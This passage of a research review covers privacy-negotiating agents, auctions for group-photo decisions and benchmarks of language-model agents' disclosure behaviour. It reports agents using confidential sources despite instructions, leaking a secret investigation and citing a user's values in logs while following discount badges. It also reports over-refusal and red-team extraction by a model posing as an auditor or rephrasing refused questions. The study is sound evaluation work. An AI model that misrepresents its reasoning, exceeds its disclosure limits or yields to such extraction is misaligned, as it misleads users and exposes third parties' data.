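The co-owner's agent then compares the uploader's offer with the reply it would make. It adds the difference in distance to the difference in closeness, which gives 2 + 1 = 3, and accepts only if the total is within a set tolerance. The tolerance in the example is zero, so the agent rejects the offer and proposes ⟨3, 7⟩. The uploader ranks security first and benevolence second, and her agent replies with ⟨3, 8⟩. On the next turn, the co-owner's agent would also propose ⟨3, 8⟩, so it accepts.

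The co-owner loses a lot of privacy by being benevolent. The uploader gets exactly the closeness she asked for, and people three links away from the co-owner can see a photo that was meant for direct contacts.

If the co-owner ranked power first and benevolence last, the same rules would produce a first reply of ⟨1, 4⟩ instead of ⟨3, 7⟩. The uploader's agent would gradually concede on distance, but the two agents would end up repeating their offers without agreeing, one at ⟨1, 7⟩ and the other at ⟨1, 5⟩. The photo would stay private because of a small disagreement about closeness, although both users wanted to share it. With a tolerance of 2, they would settle on ⟨1, 5⟩. The tolerance therefore matters as much as the values, and users would need some help choosing it.

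A fifth value, self-direction, makes an agent more flexible. If it ranks high enough, the agent tries two strategies by swapping the two values below it on every other turn. Mosca and colleagues prove that a negotiation always ends, either in an agreement or when the system recognises a deadlock. They also prove that the outcome is consistent with the users' values, but only in the sense that the agents followed the rules. They did not test the protocol with people.

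### Arguing without giving too much away

A user may have to reveal what they want to hide in order to explain why a photo should stay private. *PACCART* presents an agent designed to limit this disclosure. One agent defends a decision about the photo and another attacks it. They take turns adding arguments until one has nothing useful to add and forfeits.

The agent has three ways to control what it reveals. It can make one short argument at a time instead of using everything that might help. It can sort its information into levels by how much the user would mind revealing it, and start with the least sensitive. Each time it runs out of arguments on one level, it can give up with some probability instead of moving to the next. If it has a 75% chance of continuing each time, an agent with four levels has a 42% chance of being willing to use the last one (0.75³), and an agent with ten levels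 has a 7.5% chance (0.75⁹).

PACCART adjusts these settings to five types of user, from people who know and care a lot about privacy to those who are marginally concerned. Users who know more get more levels, and users more motivated to protect their privacy get an agent that gives up sooner. In simulated disputes, an agent without these adjustments, which used all its useful arguments at once, won 18.5% of the time and kept 66% of its information hidden. For each of the five adjusted agents, the average of the win rate and the share of information kept hidden was between 60% and 70%. *PACCART* treats these similar averages as evidence that the agent serves different users equally.

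But the results behind these averages varied widely between users. The agent for the most privacy-conscious users hid the most information and won the fewest disputes. If such a user objects to a photo, the agent may keep the reason private but lose the dispute, and sharing the photo could do more harm than revealing the reason. The adjusted agents' advantage over the unadjusted agent may also have little to do with personalisation. All five adjusted agents used the shortest arguments, and in a separate test, shorter arguments improved both the win rate and concealment for any agent.

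In a survey, 105 people read descriptions of the agent and rated how much they would trust it on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 2.86 for a basic version and 3.47 for the full version, which could also work in teams and explain its actions. When participants rated the basic version again at the end, its average fell to 2.36, so comparing the versions affected their ratings. Among the eight most privacy-conscious participants, the full version had no significant advantage.

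### Predicting what the others want

Before anyone argues, an agent can also try to predict what the other co-owners want and decide whether to yield. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and desires "theory of mind". In *Mitigating Privacy Conflicts with Computational Theory of Mind*, Erdogan, Aydın and colleagues (2025) built agents with a simple version of this ability.

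The agents were based on a game that Aydın, Ulusoy and colleagues (2025) had studied with 40 people. Participants photographed themselves imitating emojis, and the game combined each picture with three other people's into a group photo. Participants then bid credits for or against sharing it. The other three players were programs with preset choices. After seeing those choices, participants could revise their decision and bid. In 640 plays, they changed their decision 52 times, 36 of them from sharing to not sharing. They kept their decision but raised their bid 79 times, 48 of them to oppose sharing. Participants were apparently more willing to yield to someone's wish for privacy than to someone's wish to share.

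The most successful agent copies this pattern. If its user wants to share but it expects most others to object, it votes against sharing. If its user objects and it expects most others to want to share, it raises its bid. When it expects the others to agree with its user, it bids low to save credits.

The agent starts by assuming that other people feel the same way as its user about each type of picture. The learning version then updates its estimate q of how likely they are to share:

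- after a decision to share: new q = 0.9q + 0.1
- after a decision not to share: new q = 0.9q

Starting from 0.5, three refusals in a row lower the estimate to about 0.36.

Erdogan and colleagues simulated each agent playing 1,000 rounds against three simple opponents, and repeated this ten times. A privacy violation is a round in which the group shares the photo against someone's wishes. The last three agents in the table use learning.

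| Agent's strategy | Credits spent | Violations of its user's privacy | Rounds violating another person's privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores what others want | 5,022 | 190 | 365 |
| Follows the expected majority | 2,378 | 246 | 368 |
| Pushes for its user's preference | 8,763 | 106 | 375 |
| Protects privacy on both sides | 5,363 | 110 | 225 |

The agent that protects privacy on both sides did almost as well for its user as the agent that pushes for its user's preference. It did so at much lower cost, and it did far better for everyone else. Without learning, it had 144 violations of its user's privacy and 274 rounds in which someone else's privacy was violated. So more than half of the improvement over the first agent came from the strategy, and the rest from learning what others want.

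However, the researchers did not count the times when someone wanted to share a photo and could not. An agent that always bid heavily against sharing would therefore score very well on these measures. The opponents made fixed bids, so they could not exploit an agent that gives way whenever it expects objections. Real co-owners could learn to do this by objecting even when they don't mind a photo being shared.

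### Overstated preferences and the Clarke tax

ELVIRA and Elessar, like any method that responds to the strength of people's preferences, give people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose Alice would gain 6 from posting a photo, and Bob would gain 10 from keeping it private. If their agents report these numbers honestly, the photo stays private. If Alice's agent reports 15, the photo goes up, so Alice gains 6 and Bob misses out on 10. Next time, Bob's agent might report 20, and before long neither side could tell from the numbers how much the other stands to gain.

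One response is to make people pay for getting their way. Ulusoy and Yolum (2021) describe the Clarke tax as an auction in which participants bid for possible actions. In the standard form, a participant pays only if their bid changes the outcome, and the payment equals what the others lose from that change, as measured by the others' bids. With two participants, the winner pays the loser's bid.

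| Alice's bid | Bob's bid | Outcome | Alice's gain after payment | Bob's gain after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | private | 0 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| 15 | 10 | posted | 6 − 10 = −4 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | posted | 6 − 5 = 1 | 0 |

In the first row, Alice and Bob both bid honestly. In the second, Alice exaggerates and ends up worse off than if she had been honest. In the third, Bob tries to save credits by understating his preference, and loses something that was worth more to him than its price. Neither can lower the price of winning by changing their own bid, because the price depends only on the other person's bid. They do best by bidding what the outcome is worth to them.

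Getting honest bids this way has drawbacks. Bob has to pay 6 to keep a picture of himself private, which many people would consider his right. The payment cannot go to Alice, because she would then have a reason to bid 9 and collect more. It has to leave the group, so Bob and Alice together keep only 4 of the 10 that the outcome is worth.

The tax is also vulnerable to collusion. Suppose Alice and Carol would each gain 3 from posting the photo, and Bob would still gain 10 from keeping it private. If both women bid 11, their total of 22 beats Bob's 10, and the photo goes up. Either woman's bid would have been enough without the other's, so neither changed the outcome and neither pays the tax.

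Limited budgets cause further problems. Someone who has run out of credits cannot protect their privacy, and someone who expects a more important photo next week has a reason to bid less than the current one is worth to them. In 160 of the 640 plays of the emoji game, participants lowered their bids after seeing the others' choices. Erdogan and colleagues interpret this as saving for later rounds.

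In *PANO* (Ulusoy and Yolum, 2018), agents bid on their users' behalf under a modified Clarke tax, which charges those whose privacy settings win. Each user has a separate budget for each group of people, so credits earned with one group can be spent only with that group. This prevents someone from saving credits on trivial photos with acquaintances and then using them to overrule a close friend. Separate budgets would not by themselves stop two members of the same group from coordinating their bids.

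Changing the payment rule can also remove the reason to bid honestly. In Erdogan and colleagues' simulations, an agent on the winning side pays its own bid, plus a flat tax of 5 credits if its bid decided the outcome. If Bob knew that Alice was bidding 6, he would do better to bid 7 than 10. Their most successful agent bids low when it expects to win easily, and higher than its user's preference would justify when it expects opposition.

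Auctions are also hard to explain to users. Fogues and colleagues criticise an earlier system, in which people bid fake money themselves, as difficult to understand. Agents can take over the bidding, but users still have to accept losing control of a photo because they were short of credits.

### Negotiating with a company that wants the data

A company that collects data has a commercial interest in getting it and can offer money in return, whereas friends who disagree about a photo usually care about each other's feelings. Baarslag, Alan and colleagues designed an agent to negotiate with such companies in *An Automated Negotiation Agent for Permission Management*. The user's agent makes a partial offer, such as access to contacts and browsing history, and the company completes it with a price. The agent can accept any price it has received so far, ask about another combination of data or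 walk away. Each request for a price has a cost, so the agent cannot simply try every combination.

The agent values a deal as the payment minus a privacy cost for each type of data shared. It learns these costs from earlier users' choices. If someone turned down 40 points for their photos and messages but accepted 25 for their messages alone, the privacy cost of their photos must have been at least 15 points. People's choices often contradict each other, so the agent looks for the costs that conflict with them least.

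It then has to decide when another request is worthwhile. For each combination of data, it calculates the value z at which asking would just break even:

expected amount by which the new deal exceeds z = cost of asking

Suppose a request carries a 10-point penalty and is equally likely to produce a deal worth 0 or 50 points to the user, after subtracting the privacy loss. Let z be the value of the agent's best deal so far at which asking and stopping are equally good. Then 0.5 × (50 − z) = 10, so z is 30, and the agent should ask if its best deal is worth less than that. This threshold is higher than the new deal's average value of 25 because the agent can keep its old deal if the new one is worse. The agent asks about the combination with the highest z first and stops when no remaining z is higher than the value of its best deal. This strategy is optimal if the agent knows the user's privacy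 losses and how likely the company is to offer each price, but a real agent would have to estimate both.

Baarslag and colleagues tested the agent with 66 students and real data from their phones. Participants earned money for sharing contacts, messages, lists of apps, photos or browsing history, and believed the researchers would publish the data on a website. Half saw settings the agent had negotiated, and the other half saw random ones. Both groups could change the settings and request new prices, and neither knew about the agent.

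Participants made significantly fewer changes to the agent's settings than to the random ones, except in the first of eight negotiations, when the agent still relied on a short survey about their attitudes to privacy. After that, it classified them by how much they had shared without regretting it. But the agent did not save them any work. Participants with the agent reported a similar workload to the other group and requested slightly more prices, 6.8 each compared with 5.9. The researchers suggest that people who knew about the agent and had come to trust it might check its work less, which is plausible but could not be tested in this study.

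Other evidence suggests that users benefit from being able to bargain. In a study by Kuru, Aydogan and colleagues (2025), *Sharing Personal Data via Incentive-based Negotiation*, 60 people dealt with a simulated phone company that offered free minutes or mobile data in return for personal information. In one session they could only accept or reject its offers, and in the other they could also make counter-offers. Bargaining raised the number of agreements from 49 to 58 and users' average outcome from 38.6 to 48.1 on a 100-point scale, with no significant change in the company's outcome. People unconcerned about privacy gained almost nothing from bargaining.

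These participants negotiated for themselves, and only the company had an agent. Kuru and colleagues also modeled each participant's preferences, and the model's scores for the offers correlated strongly with the participant's own ratings in most sessions. An agent could use such a model to bargain for its user. The model accounts for data that is riskier in combination, such as location and occupation, which together can reveal someone's employer. But it counts only the most sensitive item or combination when calculating an offer's privacy loss. Once an offer includes that item or combination, the company can ask for any amount of less sensitive data without increasing the calculated loss.

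Filipczuk, Baarslag and colleagues found that people shared data 2.5 times as often when they could negotiate as when they had to accept or refuse all of a service's requests, and they regretted their decisions no more. For the user, this may simply mean better deals. But in the 2017 phone study, participants could sell contacts and messages that contained other people's details, and those people had no agent in the negotiation and received none of the money.

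## Whether language-model agents act on the values and limits they are given

An agent can correctly predict what its user would want and still do something else. In most of the tests in the previous sections, a language model made one judgement about one described request. On a real task, an agent takes many steps, and web pages, messages and other people's agents can influence what it does.

### A user's values in the prompt of a web agent

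In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate websites by clicking, typing and scrolling. They built copies of six sites, including a shop resembling Amazon and a restaurant guide resembling Yelp. They tested OpenAI's Operator agent and agents running on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 14 tasks, including buying milk, booking a flight and choosing a café to work in.

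The prompt introduced the user as Sarah, a 30-year-old who prioritises one of six values in her daily life, and defined that value. The six were universalism, frugality, convenience, conformity, tradition and innovation. Only universalism, conformity and tradition are among Schwartz's ten values. Other runs used a more concrete preference, such as vegan food or luxury, and baseline runs had only the task. The analysis covered the 427 runs that reached the final page, about three-quarters of the total.

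To compare two runs, they counted each pair of consecutive actions. A run of "search, filter, select" contains the pairs (search, filter) and (filter, select). A run of "search, filter, scroll, select" contains three pairs, one of which also appears in the first run. The measure of similarity is the cosine between the two sets of counts, which here is

1 / √(2 × 3) ≈ 0.41.

Identical runs have a similarity of 1, and runs with no pairs in common have a similarity of 0. Runs with the same value or preference had an average similarity of 0.17, against 0.08 for runs with different ones. So the prompt affected how the agents worked, but even runs with the same value or preference had little in common. The task, the site and the model probably mattered more.

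Agents with a value in their prompt tended to look at more of the page, compare items and explain how the value applied. One DeepSeek agent decided that a user who values tradition would like a family-owned or long-established café, then searched the descriptions for one. Agents with a concrete preference usually went straight to a matching filter or search term. Final choices also changed, for example shifting towards organic products when the prompt included universalism.

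### Citing a value while following a discount

In other runs, the agent cited the value but followed a generic cue. Some agents clicked on discounts, citing universalism, which has no obvious connection with a lower price. Another agent planned to look for a traditional café, but then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. When nothing on the page suited the value, an agent might stretch the value's meaning, for instance by describing organic milk as innovative. Agents buying headphones for frugal shoppers consistently chose the first pair with a discount badge, although comparable pairs without a badge cost less.

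The prompt also included an instruction to report how the agent was thinking about the user's value when relevant. An agent that mentions universalism is following that instruction, so the mention is only weak evidence that universalism influenced its choice. Sarah could read a log full of references to her values and wrongly conclude that the agent had acted on them.

Badges for discounts and bestsellers seem to have shortened the agents' searches. With a value in the prompt, GPT-4o averaged 2.6 steps on tasks with badges and 5.9 on tasks without them. Claude averaged 3.4 steps with badges and 6.4 without, while Operator's difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Only six of the 14 tasks had badges, so other differences between tasks could explain part of the gap, although the effect remained when the researchers controlled for the type of task.

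Runs that served the stated value took about 1.8 more steps on average than runs that did not. Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggest that agents may need to deliberate longer to act on a value. But the relationship is weak, so forcing an agent to take more steps might not help much. They report that the relationship accounts for 13% of the variation in the number of steps, but the figure calculated from their test statistic is only about 3%.

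Without a stated value, the agents favoured low prices and popular, well-rated items. All the milk they bought was among the cheapest 40% of the options. The sites' rankings may have encouraged this, because they came from a language model instructed to consider price and signs of quality. An agent that ignored its prompt could therefore still seem to serve a frugal user, so values that conflict with this default, such as tradition, are a better test. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less easily distracted.

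### Limits on what an agent may disclose

Values are vague, so an agent might do better with explicit limits. In *POLAR-Bench*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave models a private document, a task and a privacy policy written for the user. A second model tried to extract protected details, for example by posing as an auditor or asking a series of narrower questions. Some policies named the protected fields. Others set conditions, such as disclosing medications only to a clinician, or conflicted with the task.

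Frontier models withheld over 99% of the protected details, while the weakest small open-weight models leaked more than half. Some models protected privacy partly by sharing too little. For example, Llama 3.3 70B withheld 98% of the protected details but passed on only 75% of what the task required. The scoring checked only whether the details themselves appeared in the conversation, so it would miss hints that let the other side infer a protected detail.

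Agents did much worse when they had to work out the limits for themselves. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 986 sequences of about six tasks each, which involved mail, calendars, notes and social media. New messages arrived between tasks. Nothing carried a label such as "confidential", so the agent had to infer who was allowed to know what.

In a pilot study with OpenClaw, a personal agent program, an agent scheduled a meeting to dismiss an employee and told the employee that the company had secretly investigated them. The pilot found 87 privacy failures, 67 of them in steps where the agent had completed the user's task. A user who checked only whether the task was done would have missed most of these failures.

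In the main test, the models completed 68.1% to 89.5% of individual tasks without a leak, but only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. The risk of a leak in each task adds up over a sequence, which could explain most of this drop even if agents do not become more careless as they go on. If an agent has an 89.5% chance of avoiding a leak in each task, independently of the others, its chance of getting through six tasks without one is 0.895⁶, or about 51%. At 68.1% per task, the chance is about 10%. Both figures are close to the test results.

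A prompt telling the agent to protect privacy changed the success rate on individual tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points, and sometimes lowered it. PrivacyFlow, the researchers' own method, makes the model plan its disclosures before it acts. The model records the source of each piece of information and the reason for sharing it, then considers what the recipient already knows and could infer. It can then remove details, block the disclosure or consult the user. PrivacyFlow raised the share of sequences without a leak by 22 to 55 percentage points.

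The model had no more information about the people involved than before, except when it consulted the user, so many of the earlier leaks must have come from failing to use information it already had. The agents kept most of their usefulness under this method, but letting the model ask the user more often gave the user more decisions to make.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) also tested three agents without an attacker, on 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer support and personal productivity. None of the agents completed every task both correctly and safely.

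### Choosing where to look for information

An agent makes a privacy decision when it chooses where to look something up, even before it shares anything. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has a flight number and needs the arrival terminal to book a ride. It can ask the user, check a public flight-tracking page or open the user's travel account, which also contains passport and payment details.

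The researchers wrote 55 tasks in which all three kinds of source gave the same answer. They tested five open-weight models and analysed 3,300 valid runs per model in each condition. With the user available and no guidance about privacy, the agents used the confidential source in 30% of runs on average. The average rose to 45% when the user was unavailable, even though the public source was still sufficient. Describing the request as urgent made no difference.

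The averages hide large differences between models. When the user was available, gpt-oss-120b used the confidential source in only 10% of runs, compared with 45% for Gemma 4 26B. But gpt-oss-120b's low rate depended heavily on being able to ask the user, and it rose to 42% when the user was unavailable. With the user available, the model relied on the user alone in 58% of runs and opened the confidential source in 24% of the rest. If it had kept to that proportion when the user was unavailable, its overall rate would have risen only to 24%.

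Nobody had told the agents in these runs which sources to prefer, so none of them was disobeying an instruction. The researchers then added an instruction to use the least intrusive source that was sufficient, labels showing how intrusive each source was, or both. The labels were "minimal" for asking the user, "low" for the public source and "extreme" for the confidential one.

| Guidance, with the user available | Average use of the confidential source |
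|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| Instruction only | 28.9% |
| Labels only | 22.7% |
| Instruction and labels | about 15% |

Agents given only the instruction had to judge which source was least intrusive, while those given only the labels had that information but no instruction to act on it. Agents given both still opened the confidential source in about 15% of runs, the clearest sign in this study that agents can fail to act on a known limit. The rate varied widely by model, from about 2% for gpt-oss-120b to 28% for Gemma. The study did not include any of the strongest proprietary models.

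The confidential source may not always be the worst choice. The travel account belongs to the user, and some users would rather have their agent open it than interrupt them. Biéchy and colleagues worry that the agent would then have the passport details in later steps and could leak them. This concern is reasonable given how often agents leaked information in PrivacyFlow's tests, but the risk should be weighed against the inconvenience of interrupting the user.

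### When two people's agents exchange information

An agent may also have to deal with an agent that serves someone else. *How Should Your Agent Talk to Mine?* (2026) introduces SharedOS, a system in which such agents exchange information, and uses it to study the trade-off between usefulness and protection in six models from three providers. An agent can always protect more by refusing more, but this makes it less useful. A better policy gives more protection for the same usefulness. In these tests, only policies that named specific categories of information did this, and general privacy instructions had no statistically detectable effect.

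Aicoo, a company building a service that connects personal agents, reports similar results from a benchmark with two fictional colleagues. Tina's agent asks Alex's agent about his notes and to-do lists, and half the questions concern sensitive subjects such as his health or finances. Tina's agent also asks for changes to Alex's files, including changes it has no right to request. The test compares the files before and after each request, so an agent gets no credit for claiming to refuse a change that it made.

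Without privacy instructions, five models leaked sensitive information in 83% to 93% of cases. A sentence asking the agent to try not to share personal information lowered the rate by 0 to 14 percentage points. A list of what to share and what to refuse lowered it by 69 to 92 points. But when Tina's agent could repeat refused questions with new wording or a business reason, the leak rate with the list rose from 14% to 33%. In SharedOS's tests, protection also weakened over several turns.

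In Aicoo's tests, telling Alex's agent that Tina was a colleague on a shared project increased leaks about his personal relationships but had little effect on leaks of financial or health data. With SharedOS, the effect of the requester's relationship to the user also varied by category, and refusing too much became a bigger problem than leaking. A user who keeps adding prohibitions could therefore end up with an agent of little use to their colleagues.

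These results support turning a user's values into specific limits before the agent starts work, but those limits cannot cover every case. If a user allows questions about project budgets and prohibits questions about pay, the agent still has to decide what to do with a budget that includes a colleague's salary. A designer can also use fixed rules for part of the decision instead of leaving it all to the model, as in ARIEL.

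### When an agent receives a platform's recommendations

Online shops and booking sites have mostly designed their recommendations for people. Two position papers discuss what would change if a personal agent received the recommendations instead. Both papers offer proposals and predictions but do not test them.

In *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, Sun (2026) considers an agent that works only for its user and shops on several platforms. Platforms currently have to guess what people want, largely from what they click on and buy. An agent could instead send an explicit goal, such as the longest battery life for under $1,000, and check whether the results meet it. It could also compare platforms and draw on the user's history with all of them, while each platform would see only its own part of that history.

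Sun expects visual persuasion to matter less when agents exchange data with platforms directly. Gebreegziabher and colleagues' results suggest that it still matters when agents use ordinary web pages. A direct connection would remove the red badge, but the data could still mark an item as a bestseller. Sun warns that sellers may tailor such data to manipulate agents.

Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are We Recommending To?*, raise a related problem with advertising. Sponsored placements lose much of their value if no person sees them, so platforms may let advertisers pay to influence the data that agents read. The paper proposes research into disclosing and auditing such payments. Without disclosure, an agent could not easily tell whether a high score reflected quality or payment.

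An explicit goal also reveals information about the user. Sun expects platforms to infer the user's wider situation from an agent's goal. For example, a request for a hotel with step-free access near a cancer clinic could reveal a lot about the user's health. The agent could instead request all the hotels in the district and apply the sensitive conditions itself, although the platform would still learn the district and the dates.

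The agent may also pursue the wrong goal. In Sun's example, a user asks for a reliable laptop for work, and the agent buys the cheapest one with decent reviews, ignoring the user's unstated wishes about weight, appearance and brand. This is plausible, since the web agents favoured low prices and good ratings when nobody gave them a value to follow. Sun proposes that agents ask about these wishes before they buy, but notes that many users may not know exactly what they want.

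Abdollahpouri and colleagues at Spotify propose that how much a user delegates to an agent should depend on how well the user can state a preference in advance, how easily the agent can check the result, and how serious and reversible a mistake would be.

| Decision | Preference can be stated | Result can be checked | Stakes | Proposed delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the usual printer paper | high | high | low | full |
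| Preparing a morning news briefing | medium | medium | low | medium |
| Choosing family health insurance | medium | medium | high | medium to high |
| Finding a birthday gift for a sister | low | low | medium | low |
| Planning a honeymoon | low | low | high | minimal |

The insurance example does not fit their rule that higher stakes call for less delegation. Its ratings match those of the news briefing except that its stakes are higher, yet they propose delegating more of it. The scheme also has no separate criterion for effects on people other than the user. Someone posting a group photo can name an audience, and the agent can check that only those people have access, so the first two criteria favour delegation. Whether the other people in the photo agree would count only if the designer included harm to them in the stakes.

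## Explanation, correction and the decision when to ask the user

A user who delegates only part of a decision still has to judge the rest, so they need to know what the agent recommends and why. Involving the user takes some of their attention, so the agent has to choose which decisions are worth asking about.

### Explaining a recommendation

ELVIRA scores each possible audience for a group photo on the co-owners' utilities and values, and its designers tested three ways of presenting the result. All three began by listing the audience each person had asked for. The plainest version then described the recommendation as "the best compromise that solves the conflict" and gave no reasons. A general explanation added the recommendation's advantages. In one example, Alice is told that "everyone's privacy would be preserved and you would get your way". A contrastive explanation instead gave the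 drawbacks of the user's own choice. Alice is told that if she insisted on hers, "you would not make others happy and everyone would not compromise the same". The idea behind this version is that people who ask for a reason often want to know why they didn't get what they expected.

In the test, 64 people each considered three conflicts. For each conflict, they imagined being in a photo and chose an audience for it, and a program generated made-up preferences for two other people. They then saw the plain version and both explanations, and rated each on eight statements, such as whether it was complete and useful. Both explanations scored significantly higher than the plain version on every statement, but neither was significantly better than the other overall.

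The designers also looked separately at the 71 conflicts in which ELVIRA recommended the participant's own choice and the 121 in which it did not. Participants tended to prefer the general explanation when the recommendation matched their choice and the contrastive one when it didn't. The final version of ELVIRA follows this pattern, which seems sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only one of the 16 comparisons (eight statements in two groups) was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

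A more serious problem is that Alice's explanation is partly wrong. ELVIRA tells her that she gets her way, but she asked for ⟨2, 2⟩ and it recommends ⟨2, 3⟩. It uses that phrase whenever its rules classify an audience as promoting self-enhancement. It also tells her that everyone would compromise equally, but this only means that nobody had asked for the recommended audience. Bob, for example, gives up nothing according to ELVIRA's own formula.

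The study measured how satisfied people were with the text, not whether it helped them spot a bad recommendation. Participants could not reply, so a user who noticed a wrong reason could not correct it. The designers leave such a dialogue to later work. Explanations can also reveal too much. Alice learns exactly what Bob and Charlie wanted, which could be awkward if Bob had asked for a small audience to keep the photo from one of her friends.

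### Notify, recommend or decide

An agent can notify its user of a request and leave the decision to them, recommend an answer, or decide by itself. Marky, Stöver and colleagues (2024), in *Decide Yourself or Delegate*, asked 1,126 people which they would want from an assistant that handles requests for data from smart devices such as cameras and presence sensors. Before participants saw any specific situation, 41% ranked the recommending assistant first, 35% the notifying one and about 23% the deciding one. More than half ranked the deciding assistant last. Many wanted to make conscious decisions themselves, and some did not trust AI to make them.

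Their answers changed when they considered 18 scenarios that varied the place, the type of data and the number of requests. With five requests a day, the three assistants came first about equally often. The assistant that decides by itself was ranked first by 49% with 25 requests and by 61% with 100. Marky and colleagues conclude that people exclusively prefer full autonomy when requests are frequent. This holds for the most common choice in each group of users, but 39% of answers still favoured another assistant at 100 requests a day.

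The groups came from a short questionnaire about how much people knew about protecting their privacy and how motivated they were to do it. When there were few requests, people who scored high on both usually wanted only notifications, partly because an assistant has to collect data about its user to make recommendations. People who scored low on both preferred the assistant that made decisions for them in almost every scenario. Many of those who knew little but were more motivated valued recommendations, because they got help and kept the final say.

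In someone else's home, participants ranked the recommending assistant first more often than the deciding one, but in their own home most groups were content to let the assistant decide. This fits poorly with the researchers' advice to give users the most control at home. The type of data had no clear effect on which assistant participants chose, but it did affect what they would allow. They accepted 25% of requests for video, audio and biometric data, compared with about 45% for shopping behaviour or presence.

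The participants, who were 61% male and 27 years old on average, were answering questions about imagined devices. Their answers probably show a dislike of constant interruptions more than a wish to give up control. The researchers therefore also suggest making fewer requests and offering to remember an answer for next time. A few participants asked what would happen if they ignored a notification. If a user ignores a request to disclose information, the safe choice is surely not to disclose it.

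### When a question is worth its cost

The number of requests is a crude guide to when an agent should ask, because one of the hundred may matter far more than the rest. A better rule for a single decision is to ask when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of interrupting the user. Let p be the probability that the user would object to a disclosure. Then

expected cost of sharing = p × harm of an unwanted disclosure

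expected cost of withholding = (1 − p) × loss from a needless refusal

Without asking, the agent would choose the option with the lower number. It should ask the user if even that number is higher than the burden of a question.

Suppose a needless refusal costs the user 4 points and a question costs 1.

| Request | Chance the user objects | Harm if they do | Expected cost of sharing | Expected cost of withholding | Decision |
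|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number, to a familiar restaurant | 5% | 10 | 0.5 | 3.8 | share |
| Phone number, to an unknown website | 40% | 10 | 4.0 | 2.4 | ask |
| Public photo that shows the user's street | 1% | 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.96 | ask |

The agent is 95% sure that the user would agree to the restaurant's request and shares the number. It is 99% sure about the photo but asks anyway, because a stalker might recognise the street. An agent that asked whenever its confidence fell below 97% would get both cases wrong, bothering the user about the restaurant and posting the photo. If asking a question carried a penalty of 5 points, perhaps because the user was driving, the agent should withhold the photo without asking.

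To post the photo without asking, the agent would need to put the chance of an objection below 0.1%. Current methods probably can't estimate such small probabilities for one person. The agent also has to know how bad the harm could be. If the user has never mentioned a stalker, the agent may assume that posting the photo would do the same harm as sharing the phone number, and post it. A designer could therefore require the agent to ask before disclosing certain kinds of information, such as a home address, whatever its estimates.

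Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a more general version of the rule, which also covers questions that only partly settle the matter:

value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and acts when no question is worth asking. If the answer would remove all uncertainty about the user's intent, the question's value equals the expected loss from an error, as in the table. In one method, a language model estimates how likely each possible intent is. It then generates possible answers to a multiple-choice or yes-or-no question and estimates how each would change those probabilities.

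Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question. They describe the method as parameter-free because nobody has to tune a confidence threshold, but someone still has to set the penalty for each question and the value of each outcome. In the tests, a correct diagnosis was given ten times the value of a correctly guessed animal. None of the tasks involved privacy, where those numbers are harder to set.

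Privacy agents have mostly used simpler rules. ARIEL asks the user whenever past decisions do not settle a request, whatever the stakes. *Uncertainty-aware Personal Assistant for Making Personalized Privacy Decisions* (Aycı, Sensoy and colleagues, 2022) presents PURE, an assistant that labels photos as private or public and estimates how uncertain each label is. If the uncertainty exceeds a level the user has set, PURE leaves the decision to the user. It also considers how bad each type of mistake would be for that user, so it can be more careful for someone who would much rather hide a harmless photo than expose a private one. This is closer to the cost rule, but it reflects the user's general attitude to risk and so would not single out the photo of the street.

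PURE's users still have to label every uncertain photo themselves. *PEAK* (2023) describes a second classifier that takes these photos first and passes its decision, with an explanation, back to PURE. Only the photos that PEAK can't handle well go to the user.

How much a question burdens the user also depends on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people work, and that recovering from a badly timed one takes effort. An agent could save minor questions for a quiet moment, but it has to ask about a disclosure before making it.

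An agent could find the answers to some questions itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) compares the penalty for one more search with the penalty for asking the user and waiting for a reply, which a successful search would avoid. Suppose the penalty is 0.3 points for a search and 2 points in total for asking and waiting. A search with a 20% chance of success saves 0.4 points on average, so the agent should search. If failed searches lower the chance to 10%, the average saving falls to 0.2 points and the agent should ask. When the penalty for asking is small, the best policy is to ask at once and keep searching while waiting. For a personal agent, the penalty for a search should include any loss of privacy, such as from opening the user's travel account to find an airport terminal.

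### Whether people set different limits for an agent

An agent that has watched its user share things may assume that the user would let it share the same things. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's limits stay the same when an AI agent does the sharing, in *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?* They randomly assigned 169 participants to six conditions, which varied the participant's role (the sender, the recipient or the person the information was about) and who shared the information (a human sender or the sender's AI agent).

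The 61 scenarios all broke a general privacy norm. Participants accepted or rejected nine versions of a message for each scenario they saw, a design that *CIDER* also uses. The versions combined three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. In one scenario, someone tells a mutual friend about the new routine of a survivor of partner violence. The messages range from saying only that a friend has healthier habits to naming the survivor, Emily, and saying where she jogs each morning.

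In 72% of cases, participants accepted some versions of a scenario and rejected others, so a single yes or no per scenario would have missed most of their limits. Delegation to an AI agent had no statistically significant effect on overall acceptance. When people shared their own information, delegation had an estimated negative effect on acceptance that fell just short of significance. With about 20 to 30 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

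Delegation made people more sensitive to names and other identifiers, whether the information was about the sender or someone else. The difference was clearest when people were sharing their own information. Identifiers barely affected whether they would send it themselves, but made them less willing to let an agent send it. In the questions, the agent sent the message automatically, so participants may have objected more to losing the chance to check it than to AI involvement itself. Either way, an agent that learns only from messages its user wrote will probably include names too freely.

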